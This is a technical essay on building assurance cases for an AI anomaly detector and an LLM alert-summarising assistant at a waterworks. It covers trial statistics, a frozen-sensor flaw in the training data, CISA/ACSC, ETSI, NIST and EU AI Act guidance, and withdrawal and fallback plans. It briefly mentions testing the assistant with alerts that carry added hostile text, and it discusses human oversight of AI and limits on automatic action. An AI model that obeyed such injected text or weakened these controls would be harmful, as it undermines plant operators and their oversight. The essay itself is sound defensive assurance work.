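| Risk area | Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat the claim |
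|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | At most 0.1% of the records are abnormal, and every normal combination of valve and pump states appears for at least 24 hours | Provenance record checked against the test calendar and maintenance log, plus weekly manual measurements | The level sensor misread between the manual measurements |
| Model behaviour | The detector raises an alert within five minutes in at least 90% of cases | 29 detections in 29 trials by testers who knew the detector and shifted the level reading | An attacker can also alter a flow meter, or falsifies the level in a way the testers did not try |
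| Generated outputs | Within a minute, the assistant reports a possible false reading and does not rule out an attack, in at least 95% of cases | 59 correct summaries of 59 replayed alerts, some with hostile text added | The supplier trained the model on the same incidents |
| Human use | An analyst who receives such a summary requests a measurement within 20 minutes in at least 85% of cases | 29 requests in 30 unannounced exercises across all shifts | The analysts recognised the exercises |

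The percentages determine the number of trials. If the detector caught only 90% of falsified readings, it would catch all 29 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The assistant's results meet the same standard for 95%, and the analysts' results meet it for 85%. For the second limit, the owner counted three unnecessary measurements in four weeks of normal operation. If the average were two a week, a four-week count of three or fewer would occur only about 4% of the time.

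An analyst requests a measurement only if all three steps succeed, so the owner multiplies the rates:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

This supports the 70% claim by a small margin. The multiplication is valid only if the testers measured each step on cases that had passed the previous one, so this detector must have raised all 59 replayed alerts. The case also relies on four limits, each with a 5% chance of being too favourable by luck. The owner can therefore have at least 80% confidence in all four together, and should write that figure next to the top claim.

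Even if everything in the assurance case is correct, up to three in ten falsified readings may not lead to a measurement in time. So the waterworks still needs a high-level switch that doesn't depend on the level sensor, and someone has to measure the tank by hand on a schedule.

### A weak link in the data

The training-data claim adds no percentage to the multiplication, but the other figures depend on it. Suppose a technician discovers that the level sensor was stuck for about four days in total during the six months of training data, over repeated episodes. That is around 2% of the records, 20 times the limit in the claim. The detector may have learned that a frozen level reading is normal.

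The testers in the 29 trials shifted the reading and never froze it, so their results are still correct for shifted readings. The top claim covers any falsification of ten points or more, however, including a frozen reading while the tank fills. If the detector catches only 30% of those, the success rate for frozen readings is

0.30 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24

The evidence about the assistant is unchanged. It summarised 59 alerts correctly and would probably do so again, but it has nothing to summarise when the detector raises no alert. Even if the assistant and the analysts made no mistakes, the rate could not exceed 30%. More tests of the summaries would therefore waste money until someone has cleaned the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on frozen readings.

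### One new pump

Now suppose the training data was sound, and in July the owner replaces one outlet pump with a larger one. The table shows which evidence is no longer valid after this change, and which is no longer valid after an update to the assistant's language model.

| Evidence | After the new pump | After an update to the assistant's model |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record and manual measurements | Still true of the old records, which do not include the new pump | Valid |
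| 29 detector trials | Lapsed | Valid |
| 59 replayed alerts | Valid for the old alerts, but needs some with the new pump | Lapsed |
| 30 analyst exercises | Valid unless the number of false alarms changes much | Needs a partial repeat if the summaries read differently |
| Four-week count of unnecessary measurements | Lapsed | Lapsed, because the summaries influence what analysts request |

The new pump weakens the evidence about the detector the most. Engineers first have to collect at least 24 hours of data for each new combination of valve and pump states, then retrain the detector and repeat the 29 trials. At half an hour each, the trials take about two working days. Counting unnecessary measurements takes another four weeks, so the top claim is unsupported for at least a month. The detector can keep running during that time, but the owner should not rely on it to reduce manual measurements.

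A physical check that compares the level with the flows still works after both changes, provided the new pump's flow is within the existing meter's range. The check has no training data to go out of date.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official text closest to this plant's situation. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with seven other agencies, from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and published it on 3 December. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the plant has a good use for it, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

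CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, where crude simulations can be repeated quickly. Later tests use more realistic systems, including real controllers, before the tool moves to the live plant for further testing. The 29 detector trials would fit this sequence well. Owners can also ask what the supplier tested and whether the results depend on a particular operating system or protocol.

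For logging, the agencies want a list of every AI component and everything that relies on one. The plant should record timestamped inputs and outputs, and the AI tool should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or ordinary machine. Without a separate identity, an investigator could not tell whether an analyst or a tool had changed an alert's priority.

The advice on suppliers is the most specific part. Owners should negotiate contracts that oblige the supplier to:

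- explain the AI features in the product
- provide a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components) and say where its models run
- disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- follow the owner's policy on how it may use plant data
- set out the conditions under which the operator can switch AI features off.

The agencies also suggest asking whether the product works on site without a constant internet connection.

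The human oversight a tool needs depends on what it does. Recommendations from a passive tool can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. A tool that directly influences control calls for more caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person must step in. Owners should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI systems, and include the steps for bypassing or replacing the tool in their safety and incident procedures.

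This guidance is sensible, and most of it fits the case above. Its main weakness is that it gives owners little help in deciding how much evidence is enough. It includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25%, lowers maintenance costs by 15% and raises equipment effectiveness by 10%. The assessment requires false alarms to be "rare" but gives no figure, and it sets no limit on missed failures. An owner who copied the example would have a business case but would still have to write the claims that an assurance case needs.

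The guidance is voluntary and includes no results from plants that have followed it. Five of the six companies acknowledged as contributors sell security products. This does not seem to have distorted the advice much, since the agencies tell owners to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs.

### Standards and law

CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI are broadly aligned with its use in IT settings, but their guidance still lists three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, as leading examples. One was an early version of *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which ETSI adopted as a full European Standard on 8 December, five days after the guidance came out. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

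The standard has 13 principles covering the life of an AI system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and organisations to test a system before deploying it. It only recommends that developers share their test findings and retest after a major update. The waterworks needs both when its assistant changes, so the owner has to put them in the contract.

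ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure, but sets no level of performance. A supplier could therefore meet every provision with a detector that misses four attacks in ten. The standard also has no separate provisions for industrial plants. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation, so conformity apparently does not count as proof of compliance with any particular EU law.

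NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI is at an earlier stage. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The part on cyber defence is the most relevant to a plant's security tools. The draft applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and is not meant to replace existing frameworks. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and discussed proposed changes with outside experts in April (NIST, 2026). In November, however, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

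The EU's AI Act (2024) treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes. A detector sold only for finding intruders would therefore probably fall outside this category.

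Process-measurement detectors may not meet the "solely" condition, because they find jammed valves and faulty sensors as well as forged readings. If the waterworks also used its detector to prevent equipment failures from overflowing the tank, the exclusion might no longer apply. The legal category depends on the intended purpose stated by the supplier, but a missed forgery can cause an overflow regardless of that purpose.

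### Supplier, integrator and owner

Three parties usually hold the evidence for an assurance case like this. The supplier knows how it built and tested the model. The integrator, a contractor that installs the tool, knows which historian column feeds which input, how the clocks are synchronized and who set the alert threshold. The owner knows the plant and is the only party that can decide how many missed attacks it can tolerate.

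ETSI divides the work differently, among developers, system operators and data custodians, who control data access and integrity. A contractor that deploys a system for another organisation and the organisation that runs it both count as system operators. Both can therefore have a duty to test the system before deployment, and each may assume that the other has done it. The simplest remedy is a contract that names one party responsible for each item of evidence in the assurance case.

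Retraining a model also gives the operator new duties. ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a waterworks that retrains its detector on its own data takes on developers' duties, including keeping an audit trail. ETSI also notes that an operator that changes a system can become a "provider" under the AI Act, with different legal obligations from those of a user. Owners should check which duties they would take on before they accept a product whose main selling point is that it keeps learning on site.

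A supplier may refuse to describe its training data, and a small utility has little bargaining power. ETSI allows operators to use a poorly documented model if they assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and justify the choice in writing, for instance on the grounds that no other supplier exists. In the assurance case, the owner would then mark the training-data claim as unsupported. More trials of the detector can make up for some of the missing evidence, but they can't rule out a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

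### From advice to automatic action

As long as the tools only advise, an unnecessary alert just means that someone from the waterworks walks to the tank. Two a week is about 100 a year, which is annoying but harmless. If the detector could close the inlet valve itself, the same error rate would interrupt the supply to the tank about 100 times a year. The true number would probably be higher, because no analyst would dismiss the obvious false alarms before the valve closed.

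Suppose the owner would accept one false closure a year. To support that limit with the same confidence as before, the detector would have to run for three years, with its output disconnected from the valve, without calling for a closure by mistake. A detector that averaged one false closure a year would still produce none in about 5% of three-year periods. Replaying three years of historian data would be quicker, provided the plant hasn't changed much since the data was recorded.

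Permission to close alerts falls between advice and automatic action. The owner would need to replay 299 attack alerts without one wrong closure to support a claim that the assistant wrongly closes at most 1% of alerts on real attacks, compared with 59 for the claim about summaries. Few plants have 299 realistic examples, which is a good reason to leave closing alerts to people.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved. If a tank does need an automatic response, a float switch that shuts the inlet valve at a fixed height is far easier to test than a learned model.

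### Withdrawal and fallback

The owner needs to decide in advance which test results would justify withdrawing a tool from service. Suppose testers plant ten falsified readings a month in a copy of the detector's live data. A detector that catches 90% of falsified readings would still miss two or more in about 26% of months, so withdrawing it after two misses would remove a good detector every few months.

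| Misses in ten that trigger withdrawal | Chance in a month if the detector still catches 90% | Chance in a month if it now catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 83% |

A reasonable rule might be to run more trials after two misses and withdraw the detector after four. If its score on the daily test of fixed readings changes, the detector should go out of service that day, regardless of the number of misses. The shift supervisor needs the authority to withdraw it at any hour without calling the supplier.

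Withdrawing the tool should stop its output from reaching analysts but keep the model, settings and logs for the investigation. Reinstalling the software straight away could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Someone also has to review what people have done on the tool's advice since it last passed a test. If the tool has been misclassifying forged readings as sensor faults for three weeks, several attacks may be listed in the maintenance queue as faults.

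The hard part of a fallback plan is staffing it. If the assistant stops, alerts arrive without summaries and each takes an extra five minutes, which at 40 alerts a day adds more than three hours of work. If the detector stops, the physical check and fixed alarms can continue, and technicians can measure the tank more often. ETSI requires owners to write and test a recovery plan. For the waterworks, that means running a full shift without the tools to see whether the staff can keep up.

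After engineers roll the tool back to a trusted version, they should watch its output for a while before analysts see it again. Once they know what caused the failure, they can use evidence from before it. For example, if a contractor raised the alert threshold by mistake, the original 29 trials are valid again as soon as someone resets it. If the cause is still unknown, the owner should repeat the trials.

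Ordinary incident procedures may not fit a failure that involved no intruder. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update the agency's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cyber attacks that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would cover a detector that has learned to accept a frozen level reading, a failure that a team looking only for a break-in could miss.

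### What a small utility can afford

A waterworks with four analysts and no data scientist may reasonably object that it can't run all 118 trials, replays and exercises that the case above needs. The 30 exercises are the hardest, because each analyst would face seven or eight and would soon learn to recognise them.

A small utility can do less if it also claims less. Ten trials without a failure support a rate of about 74%, at the same 95% confidence as before. If the owner runs only ten at each of the three steps, the top claim falls to

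0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.41

A claim of about 40% from 30 tests is too weak to justify fewer manual measurements, but it may be good enough for a tool that only adds a chance of catching something the staff would have missed. ETSI lets operators consider cost when they choose controls, in line with the risk they are willing to accept.

Utilities can also share some of the testing. Results from testing an assistant's summaries should apply fairly well to other waterworks that use the same model, instructions and log format, so ten such utilities could divide the 59 replays between them. Results from detector trials transfer poorly because each detector was trained on data from a different plant, and results from exercises with analysts don't transfer at all. If a utility cannot afford even ten trials of its own detector, it should probably spend the money on a second level sensor of a different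 type.

### Updates and yearly certificates

An annual certificate is poorly suited to a language model that changes every month. If an assessor tests the January version and the supplier replaces it in February, the certificate describes the running model for only one month of the year. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, but it does not define "major". A small change to the assistant's instructions might affect its summaries more than a new model version does.

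Owners can slow the changes down. ETSI suggests that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which would let the waterworks keep one version for six months while it tests the next. Security fixes cannot wait that long, but the owner could repeat the 59 replays before installing them. This would take one person about two hours, at two minutes to judge each summary. The count of unnecessary measurements would still become invalid, so for four weeks the owner would rely on the assistant with only part of the evidence supporting it.

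Some suppliers run the model on their own servers and may change it without notice. Running a set of test alerts through the model every day can give some warning of a change, but a language model can give different answers to the same input, so one changed summary is weak evidence. If a supplier will not promise notice of changes, the owner cannot tell which version any test result applies to, which seems reason enough to choose another supplier.

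A yearly certificate remains useful for things that change slowly, such as whether the supplier keeps records of its training data, publishes hashes and retests its own updates. The guidance that assessors use will also change. At a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile in January 2026, NIST heard questions about how stable the profile would be. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy of attacks on learned models, with a focus on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. An owner who based a test plan on the 2025 taxonomy would have to check the plan against the new draft well before a one-year certificate issued that month expired.
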